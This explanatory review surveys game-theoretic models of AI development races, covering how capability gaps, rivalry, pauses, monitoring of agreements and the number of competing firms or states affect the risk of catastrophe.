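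At high enmity, a modest improvement in the laggard's technology raises the risk from 8% to 41%, and full equality lowers it to 7%. A country that wanted to make the race safer could help the laggard catch up completely, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Helping the laggard only part of the way would raise the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* cautions against basing a policy of managing the gap on this result, and suggests that reducing enmity may work better. In the model, lower enmity never raises the disaster risk.

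The gamble also hurts the leader much more than it helps the laggard. It reduces the leader's expected payoff from −0.09 to −0.51 but raises the laggard's only from −0.88 to −0.84, so both could gain from a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study one in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up a particular technology.

### How the leader responds

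A gambling laggard gives the leader a new reason to hurry, because the laggard can no longer cause a disaster once the leader has won. The leader may therefore accept a riskier version to end the race sooner. Stafford and his co-authors compare this to a preventive attack, in which a state strikes because it expects its position to get worse.

In the 41% example, the leader stays with its weaker version because the strongest one ends the race only a quarter of the time and carries an 11% risk. The leader behaves differently when its strongest version nearly always works. Another chart in *Safety Not Guaranteed* sets α at 25%, δ1 at 5%, low-tech performance at 50%, the level-2 version's chance of ending the race at 95% and enmity at 0.3. Suppose the strongest version carries a 15% risk. The leader would deploy the weaker version, with its 5% risk, if the laggard waited. But the laggard gambles,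 since its attempt has a 35% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster.

If the leader kept to the weaker version, the laggard would get a turn in three periods out of four. Switching to the strongest version cuts that to one in twenty and raises the leader's chance of winning in the period from 34% to 80%. The chance of a disaster in the period stays about the same (15% or 16%), because the leader's extra risk replaces risk that the laggard would have created. So a laggard's corner-cutting can push the leader to cut corners too, and counting only the disasters that laggards cause would understate the effect.

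### Why a safer technology can raise the risk

In this model, making a technology safer may raise the total risk, because states that had avoided a dangerous version may start using it once it is a little safer. Stafford and his co-authors call this risk compensation.

The following figures use the same chart, with enmity at 0.3 and a gap between the states. Only δ0, the risk of the strongest version, changes.

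| Risk of the strongest version | What the states do | Disaster risk over the whole race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Wait; if they become level, use the weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | Leader uses the weaker version, laggard waits; if level, both use the strongest | 9.4% |
| 15% | Both use the strongest version throughout | 16% |
| 6% | Both use the strongest version throughout | 6.4% |

Reducing the risk of the strongest version from 25% to 15% more than quadruples the overall risk. Even at 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 25%, when nobody used that version. As long as the racers behave the same way, making the version safer lowers the overall risk, or leaves it unchanged if nobody uses it. The overall risk rises when the racers change their behaviour, at about 20% and 17%.

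Risk compensation ends once both states use their strongest version at every stage, because they have no riskier choice left. Any further improvement then reduces the overall risk. States reach this point at about 17% with enmity at 0.3 and at about 31% with enmity at 0.6, because more hostile states will deploy more dangerous versions. At the higher enmity, the same improvement from 25% to 15% lowers the overall risk from 27% to 16%. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between rivals that are only moderately hostile, since they have been holding back.

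This differs from the 2013 model, in which less burdensome precautions never make the leader less careful. In that model, every race ends with somebody building the technology, so a developer cannot leave a dangerous technology unused.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives autonomous weapons as a possible case. Major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robots for fear of mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead despite serious remaining risks. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until they are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research on weapons is generally harmful. Their advice is hard to follow because researchers would need to know how hostile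 the rivals are and how close they are to deploying.

The example also assumes, as Stafford and his co-authors do throughout, that the two states settle on the safest equilibrium available. When the strongest version carries an 18% risk, both states using it from the start is also an equilibrium, and the overall risk is then 19% instead of 9.4%. Each state would hold back only if it expected the other to. The researchers find that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, which is also when risk compensation occurs.

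### Why the 2013 model has no dangerous laggards

The laggard in the 2013 model can be just as careless as this one, but it does no harm because it never wins. The leader lowers its own safety just enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the laggard.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the leader has no such way to deter the laggard. If the laggard gets a turn, its level-1 version has the same chance of ending the race whether its rival is at level 1 or level 2. The laggard can therefore cause a disaster without overtaking the leader. The leader can only try to finish before the laggard's turn.

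### What the reversal depends on

This model differs from the 2013 one in three ways, which are not equally important. The race takes place over time, so the states can wait. The laggard can finish first by chance, and the states share the harm even when the laggard causes it.

Chance matters most, because a laggard with no hope of winning from behind would not gamble, and a gap would be safe. Luck can also produce a reversal in a model where no time passes, as it does in that of Emery-Xu and colleagues when decisiveness is fairly low. Much here depends on the assumption that a laggard's chances are the same however far ahead its rival is. Stafford and his co-authors call their assumptions about how the race ends crucial, and say that a race which ends once one side is far enough ahead would be quite different. They would expect the most corner-cutting just before that point.

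The laggard holds back mostly because it has a chance of catching up. In the example with a 41% disaster risk, each state has only a 1% chance of learning something in any period, so waiting is almost the same as losing. If that chance is 25%, with everything else the same, the laggard waits because it may well catch up before the leader wins. The risk with a gap then falls to 3%, slightly below the risk when the states are level, and the laggard would gamble only if enmity were above about 0.94. A laggard is therefore more likely to gamble where progress is slow compared with how quickly a state can deploy what it already has. The model fixes the speed of progress, so a laggard cannot respond by putting more effort into research.

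*Safety Not Guaranteed* includes a version in which a disaster hurts only the state that causes it. For example, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil while the US military was rapidly replacing its biplanes during the Second World War. In this version, the leader has no reason to act early to prevent the laggard's disaster, but the main results on gaps and on risk compensation still hold. The laggard gambles because it wants to win, and it would do so even if all the harm from failure fell on itself.

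It does matter that Stafford and his co-authors assume a state can cause a disaster with technology its rival already understands. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, as if disaster strikes when it crosses some unknown threshold, so a laggard that is only catching up adds no risk. Their assumption suits dangers that come from the power of the technology, while Stafford and his co-authors' assumption suits dangers that come from a developer's poor understanding of its own system. A laggard in AI could be dangerous because it understood its own system poorly, even if it never built anything as capable as the leader's models.

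## Close rivals that can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. The rivals in the 2013 model cannot make a pause conditional in this way, because they choose their precautions once and never see each other's response. If rivals can watch each other and change course, evenly matched ones may find it easier to hold back than unequal ones. Whether they do depends mostly on how quickly each can notice and respond to the other's actions.

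### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing, and there is a risk only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A disaster can then happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that never falls as the distance grows. A pause does not remove this risk until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and until then each firm earns

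profit = exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability),

where α is larger than β, so both earn more if both advance equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing strategy:

- A follower races until it catches up.
- A leader picks a distance above safety at which to stop, which may be zero, and then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. If waiting would cost it too much, it never stops.
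- Level firms race until they reach the safety threshold and then advance at the same speed as safety. If they are already slightly above it, they pause, and if they are far above it, they race.

Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on the hazard. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is the only equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

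The cutoffs depend on how much growth a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety. If both firms slow, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's, so its profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β). If the leader slows alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, because its rival doesn't slow. Slowing is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is larger than the growth it gives up.

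### How large a lead the leader will give up

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, a safety speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above safety. The expected value of each level firm is then 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, times its current profit if both keep pace with safety, and 1/(2 + hazard) times its current profit if they race.

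A leader at the safety threshold that slows down gives its rival the chance to draw level. If the lead is G and the rival will then pace as well, slowing is worth

1/3 + exp(−6G)/15

times the leader's current profit. The larger the lead, the longer the leader must watch it shrink before both firms pace together, so the less slowing is worth. The leader compares this with the value of racing.

| Hazard above safety | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Largest lead at which the leader slows |
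| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.4 | None, and level firms race too |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9, a leader slows down if its lead is below 0.29. At that threshold, it earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival. If the lead is larger, both firms keep racing until a disaster happens. Two evenly matched firms at the same hazard could both stay slow forever with no risk. So when the hazard is moderate, a smaller gap makes the race safer, which is the reverse of the 2013 result.

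Whether close rivals slow down together depends on what they expect of each other. At a hazard of 0.9 and a lead of 0.1, slowing is worth 0.370 to the leader if its rival will then slow down too, but only 0.340 if the rival will keep racing. Racing is worth 0.345, so the leader slows only if it expects the rival to do the same.

Neither cutoff depends on the gap, and Fudenberg and Koh do not compare the disaster risk in level and uneven races. The last column of the table comes from their formula for the leader's choice. Their leader also differs from the one in the 2013 model. Both firms have the same top speed, so the leader's only advantage is being further along, and a rival can always catch up if the leader slows. A leader with more computing power could slow down somewhat and keep its lead, so it would lose less by slowing.

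Being level also has a disadvantage. A firm that is ahead can lower the risk by slowing down because it alone sets the frontier, but a level firm that slows leaves its rival in front. The rival then sets the risk, however, and may slow down to protect its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to put an upper limit on the risk in any equilibrium when safety progresses fairly fast and firms discount the future enough.

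Firms also need to start early. At a hazard of 0.9, level firms pause only if they are within about 0.06 of the safety threshold, a distance that racing firms cover in an eighth of a period. Farther away, they race because they would lose more than they gain by waiting for safety. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less by slowing to match it. If the speed of safety research rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

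### What hidden progress does to restraint

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In an extension, a firm deploys new systems after a fixed delay, and only then do they become visible, profitable and dangerous. Two equally capable firms agree to slow down, and each threatens to race permanently if it sees the other break the agreement.

A firm that breaks away gains a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival responds. The rival never closes that gap because it can go no faster than the leader. In the example, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is at most about 0.61 periods at a hazard of 0.9, or 0.09 periods at a hazard of 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can be sustained with any delay, because breaking away is too dangerous to be worth a lead. But when there is a delay, joint racing is also an equilibrium at any hazard.

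Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow their research. In the 2013 model, a developer that sees a close rival can respond only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can also slow down, see whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival does not.

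### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger ends once both have stopped. The first firm to stop cannot threaten to resume, so it must count on its rival wanting to stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would stay where it was. At the ceiling, a firm can stop because it knows its rival will see this and stop too, having no reason to go on alone.

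In one of their examples, each firm earns a share of a market, and both its share and the market's value to it grow as it advances. The hazard of a disaster at point x is 0.2 × exp(0.4x). Each unit of technology raises the market's value at a proportional rate of 0.3. If market share is moderately sensitive to technology, a firm level with its rival gains at a rate of 0.8 by advancing. A firm far ahead gains less because it already has most of the market. The ceiling is where the hazard reaches 0.8, at about 3.5, while a firm whose rival had never left the starting point would stop at about 1.9. The chance of a disaster along the way is 78% for firms that reach the ceiling and 44% for the firm without a serious rival. If market shares were fixed at half each, both firms would stop at about 1.0, with a risk of 22%.

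Closeness clearly hurts here, because the ceiling depends on how much a level firm gains by pulling ahead. The way the race ends also fits this, since in any equilibrium the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different points below it. They can't stop together below the ceiling, because a firm that expected its rival to stop would go a little further and keep the lead.

Stopping first is even worse when firms learn about a stop only after a delay. The profits of the firm that stops shrink while its rival advances, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. If the delay is short, both always stop, but each would rather stop second, so they may overshoot the ceiling slightly.

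Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. In a special case where two rational firms would want to stop immediately if they trusted each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster news of a rival's stop can even make things worse for a while at intermediate trust, because a firm that will hear the news soon has more reason to wait for its rival to stop.

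### When one deployment ends the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the bleakest result for evenly matched rivals. Two identical players each decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and the game ends when one of them does. That player pays a cost and wins the prize if the AI is safe. A disaster hurts both equally.

Suppose the prize is worth 4, deploying costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player loses 20 in a disaster. Deploying has an expected value of 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8. A player whose rival deploys instead gets no prize and still faces the expected loss of 4. So each would rather deploy than let the rival deploy, although both would be better off if neither did.

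Doubling the cost of a disaster does not change this. The two values become −5.8 and −8, so deploying is still better by 2.2. A player prefers to deploy before its rival once the prize is worth more than 1.25, however bad a disaster would be. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 6.25, or 11.25 if a disaster costs 40. The paper calls the range between the lower and upper thresholds the suicide region. A worse disaster widens this range, so a player deploys at an expected loss in more situations. Only one player deploys, since the first deployment ends the game, but both share the danger.

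The disaster cancels out because the calculation assumes that if one player holds back, its rival deploys at that same moment, with the same chance of disaster. In the model, time spent on safety research makes the AI safer, so if holding back led the rival to do the same, waiting would reduce the risk for both. The paper defends the assumption as a description of a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to accelerate. The assumption is plausible for a rival whose plans nobody can see, but much less so for one that would visibly respond.

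Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first. In the example, if the loser received about 44% of the prize, nobody would deploy at an expected loss. The incentive grows stronger when each player believes it is the more careful one. If each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so each would rush to deploy even a worthless system. Both could believe this even if they were exactly level and equally careful.

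### One choice between pausing and racing

Roussel and colleagues leave out time. Their two states choose once between a safe moratorium and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four situations. In one, both states race, and in another, both pause. In a third, called Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and the states need to be confident in each other. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

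The table applies their formulas to the level and uneven pairs of bitter enemies described earlier. In the uneven pair, the leader wins nine races in ten when both take the same precautions.

| Harm from a disaster (a safe win is worth 1) | Level rivals | Uneven rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.3 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2.5 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
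| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Level rivals can pause together once the harm reaches about 1.6, while an uneven pair needs about 3.7 because the laggard is harder to persuade. But level rivals may also stay stuck in a race until the harm reaches about 8.9. In an uneven pair, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once the harm reaches about 1, so the laggard is then responding to a leader that is pausing.

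At a harm of 2.5, evenly matched rivals face a risk of 0% or 15%, depending on whether they trust each other. The uneven pair faces about 5%, because the laggard wins a third of the races. Close rivals can therefore pause together at a lower level of fear, but they may not do so. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the temptation to sprint is greatest between equals, which is true for states that expect the other to race.

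A state that pauses under their moratorium gives up some speed but can still win, so two pausing states are in a slower, safer race. An actual halt, which gives up the prize at least for a time, could be easier or harder to agree on. The states in the model also cannot see a pause and then respond to it, so the Trust case depends entirely on what they expect beforehand.

### Bargains that need a gap

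In these models, restraint usually means both sides slow down. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager study, only the laggard holds back, in exchange for some of the leader's other discoveries. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons could get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though security guarantees from allies also explain some of that restraint.

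When building the first powerful AI is valuable enough, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. If it is too large, the laggard cannot credibly threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to offer it anything. If it is too small, the laggard presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out. When the stakes are lower, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind.

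The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but a laggard that expects to fall further behind knows the payments will stop once it can no longer compete. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard could take it and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. In this model, the gap has to stay moderate for the bargain to last. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can work even if neither side can perfectly check what the other is doing, though their July 2022 draft is marked preliminary.

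### Time to answer a breach

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a leader can safely pause while its rival might be cheating. In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's ideas. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy, and it has to rely more on its own slower research.

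Two countries that pause can each advance in secret. Monitoring may or may not find this out before the cheater catches up. If it does, the other country starts racing again, and the cheater loses its advantage. Deterrence needs enough monitoring that cheating is no better than complying:

monitoring needed = temptation to cheat / time available to respond.

Monitoring here means the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. With Gan's payoffs, the temptation is 0.383, so with 12 months to respond, the countries need about 0.032 findings a month. Inspectors would then have only about a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Above 0.056 findings a month, monitoring would cost the countries more than they gain from the agreement,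 so they need at least 6.9 months to respond.

The time to respond shrinks during the pause even though the capability gap stays the same. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

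More equal rivals have less time.

| The two countries | Response time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follower six months behind, mostly copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, equal computing power | 4.4 | Never |
| Level, and a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
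| Level, and a 6-month head start is decisive | 6.0 | Never |

When two countries are evenly matched, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not worth much. Cheaper monitoring helps most here. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum response time would fall to about 3.4 months, and the pair with equal computing power could start an agreement after all.

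These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the countries' payoffs and took several other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The main example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In that example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart after 36 months and still reach the most advanced AI first. Cheating then benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example as a weapon.

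### When closeness helps

Gan's equal rivals have trouble slowing down together for the same reason that a delay undermines pacing between Fudenberg and Koh's level firms, because a cheater can build a lead before the other side reacts. Level rivals have the least to lose by slowing down together, and each can credibly threaten to race if the other does. That makes restraint easier if they can change their minds, see each other's choices and respond before a breakaway succeeds. If any of these conditions fails, closeness is more likely to undermine restraint, because a short sprint is enough to get ahead and a rival that has stopped for good, or has not noticed, cannot respond.

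A large gap gives the leader more time to respond but also more to protect, and it gives the laggard less reason to wait. Some laggards would gamble, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. For AI developers, the crucial question is whether a secret sprint would go unnoticed for as long as it needs to produce a lead worth having. None of these models estimates either time from data.

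## More rivals compared with closer rivals

Most of the models so far have only two competitors, so they cannot show what happens when more developers join a race. The number of developers is separate from how close they are in strength. Many models that vary the number keep the developers equally strong, so their results give no evidence about the effect of a gap between them.

### Adding teams to the 2013 model

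In the 2013 model, when every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by the enmity, regardless of the number of teams. If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.4. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.3 doesn't change this, but adding one with a capability of 0.8 lowers it to 0.1. Extra teams raise the average risk only because the top two teams then tend to be closer together.

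When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team's safety level is µ/(en), which depends on the number of teams, n, but not on the capability gap between them. Each team takes less care in a larger field because it is less likely to win, so cutting safety puts fewer wins at risk.

The table gives the disaster risk from the 2013 formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| Range of capability (µ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
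| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

The exception is private information with a wide range of capability, where five teams are slightly safer than two. At this enmity, a team's safety level is its capability divided by 1.5 if there are two teams and by 3 if there are five, so a team of a given strength is half as careful in the larger field. When µ is 4, though, many teams are strong enough to take full precautions, which requires a capability of 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. A disaster can happen only if every team falls short of that capability, which happens in 14% of races between two teams and 24% of races between five. But when all five teams fall short, the strongest is usually not far below the required capability, so it is fairly careful. These races end in disaster one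 time in six, compared with one time in three when there are two teams, so the overall risk is lower with five.

The reversal begins only when µ exceeds about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and that the separated teams would have to forget each other's capabilities.

### Splitting a fixed budget among more firms

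*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

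Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which each firm can expect to lose from the arrival of AGI rather than gain, but they all race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the same predicament with only two players.

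Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. The first firm to reach AGI gains 1 if it is safe, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. The risk of catastrophe is half the share of resources that the winner spent on speed, so a winner that did no safety work has a 50% risk. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. In equilibrium,

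risk of catastrophe = (1 − value of the race to each firm) / 4.

A firm cuts safety because it would rather win now than let the race go on. If continuing the race is worth a lot to the firm, it gains less by winning now and is more careful.

With three firms, the risk is 25% and the race is worth nothing on average to any of them. Each has a 25% chance of winning the prize safely (one third of 75%), which exactly balances the 25% chance of losing 1. The effect of more resources therefore reverses at three firms. With two, AGI's arrival benefits each firm on average, so using more resources to bring it sooner makes the race worth more and the firms more careful. With six, its arrival harms each firm on average, so bringing it sooner makes the race worth less and the firms more reckless.

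| Firms | Risk if a firm that spent everything on speed would take 20 years on average | Risk with ten times the resources per firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 28% | 29% |

If two firms shared the resources that the six firms have in the middle column, the risk would be 22% instead of 28%. The critical number also depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If each firm's loss from a catastrophe were twice the value of the prize, three firms would already be too many.

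In this model, limits on computing power can raise the risk if there are only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a related reason to care about firms' resources. In its model, firms that build on a common provider's AI compete partly on safety, so they spend more on it than they would if they coordinated. But more intense competition can reduce total safety spending by cutting the profits that fund it.

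The main results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries by the number of firms and each firm's resources. They do not compare a firm that is ahead with one that is behind, so they are not evidence that close races are dangerous.

### When two rivals are the worst case

One of the three had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. If the loosest player crosses an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits everyone. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. A number α sets how decisive a small advantage is.

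The table shows the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium when the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the value of the prize and the risk rises in proportion to looseness.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

These figures come from the requirement that no player can gain by loosening its restrictions by any amount. Polborn also gives a simpler formula, but it checks only very small changes and is too optimistic for larger groups. For ten players at α = 30, it gives 21%. Both methods give the same direction of effect. But at any number of players, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody restricts anything.

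The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe. In the 2013 model, only the winner can, so a team with many rivals rarely suffers from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, every player's technology is in use, so a player that adopts the loosest safety standards endangers itself whoever wins the prize. Extra rivals hardly reduce that danger, but they make a small loosening of standards less likely to decide the contest. The 2013 assumption fits a race that ends with a single breakthrough. AI companies currently sell their systems side by side, which is closer to Polborn's assumption.

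The players differ only in how eager they are to win, and the most eager one sets the safety level for everybody. Adding a player therefore makes the race safer only if the newcomer is no more eager than the rest.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan, who also modelled pauses between two countries, tries to measure why developers race. Three identical developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe if half of computing power goes to research. If a common rule set one research share for all three to maximize their joint payoff, the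 same period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

n × r + κ × (n − 1) × π,

where n is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Under a common rule, the required reduction is only r. There are two reasons for the difference. Each developer counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, which turns r into n × r, and each wants to take the prize from the others, which adds the rest. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 0.25% a month under a common rule and 8.3% in the race, of which the prize contributes 7.5 points.

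If speed stopped affecting who gets the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. But if each developer first took full account of the danger it creates, the risk would fall to 33%, and the prize would then explain only 39% of the original difference. The prize's share averages 65% across the two orders, or 44% when Gan starts from a risk of 25% instead of 75%. These percentages depend on the model and on how Gan set κ. Gan picked κ so that the developers would spend half their computing power on research, so the prize accounts for whatever discounting and the shared danger could not explain.

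The risk rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Halving the value of a head start in the three-developer race lowers the risk to 49%, about as much as removing one developer does. These figures assume that adding a developer does not by itself add danger if everyone's research share stays the same. If each developer brings its own danger, the pressure from the prize is greatest with three developers, and developers in a larger field may each slow down. Even then, the total risk rises with every developer added, up to five, the most Gan tried.

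The number of developers also affects whether the others slow down when one does. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. When one developer slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times what each developer has at stake apart from the prize. With two developers, any prize meets this condition. With three, the prize must be more than three times the stake, and with four, more than eight times. Otherwise the rivals do not slow, and may speed up.

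All the developers in these calculations are equally capable. Gan lists visible leads among the things that could change the results.

### When careless behaviour spreads by imitation

Evolutionary models drop the assumption that developers work out an equilibrium. Each developer follows a set strategy but tends to copy others who earn more, and the modeller sees which strategy spreads. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the game from *To regulate or not*. Pairs of developers race to complete a series of steps, and each either always takes precautions or never does. A developer that takes none avoids their cost and moves s times as fast, but it may lose everything in a disaster, and in each round customers may find out and reject its product.

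In a short race, the final prize matters far more than sales along the way. Two careful developers earn more than two careless ones if the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/s, but careful behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers end up careless although they would all earn more by being careful. If careless developers move three times as fast, carelessness spreads up to a risk of 89%. (These comparisons count only the developers' earnings, because a disaster in this game hurts nobody else.)

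A developer caught cutting corners loses only that round's sales, so detection hardly matters in a short race but matters a great deal in a long one. With the values that Cimpeanu and colleagues use and a speed gain of 1.5, careful behaviour spreads only when the risk of disaster is above 64% if nobody is ever caught. A 25% chance of detection in each round lowers this threshold to 40%, and with a 50% chance careful behaviour spreads whatever the risk. Developers may then be more cautious than is good for their earnings, and the modellers suggest that a regulator might want to encourage faster innovation.

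Each race in this game has two developers, neither of which starts ahead, although the population may have a thousand. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes a similar game with more than two companies. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that careless behaviour is much less common when a few developers take part in many races and most take part in few. They suggest that regulators could use this inequality by concentrating on the few best-connected developers. These developers are no more capable than the others, so the finding is not evidence that a large capability gap reduces careless behaviour.

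### What a merger changes

A merger always reduces the number of developers, but it can widen or narrow the capability gap. Suppose that in the 2013 model three teams, A, B and C, have capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, that µ and enmity are both 1, and that a merged team is 0.2 more capable than its stronger member. The table gives the winner's disaster risk, assuming the formulas for each case still apply after the merger.

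| | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three separate teams | 67% | 73% | 70% |
| A and B merge (1.0 against 0.4) | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| B and C merge (0.8 against 0.7) | 50% | 60% | 90% |

If the teams cannot see each other's capabilities, either merger makes the race safer because there are fewer rivals. If they can, a merger between the two laggards, B and C, cuts the leader's margin to 0.1 and raises the risk from 70% to 90%. In that case, if B and C together were only as good as B, the risk would stay at 70%.

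The same merger between laggards could have a different effect in other models. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two level rivals can be fully careful when luck matters enough, so a merger that made the race exactly level would help. A merger that only narrowed the gap might produce a laggard that gambles, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In Polborn's model, going from three players to two raises the risk slightly, unless the merger removes the player that most wanted to win.

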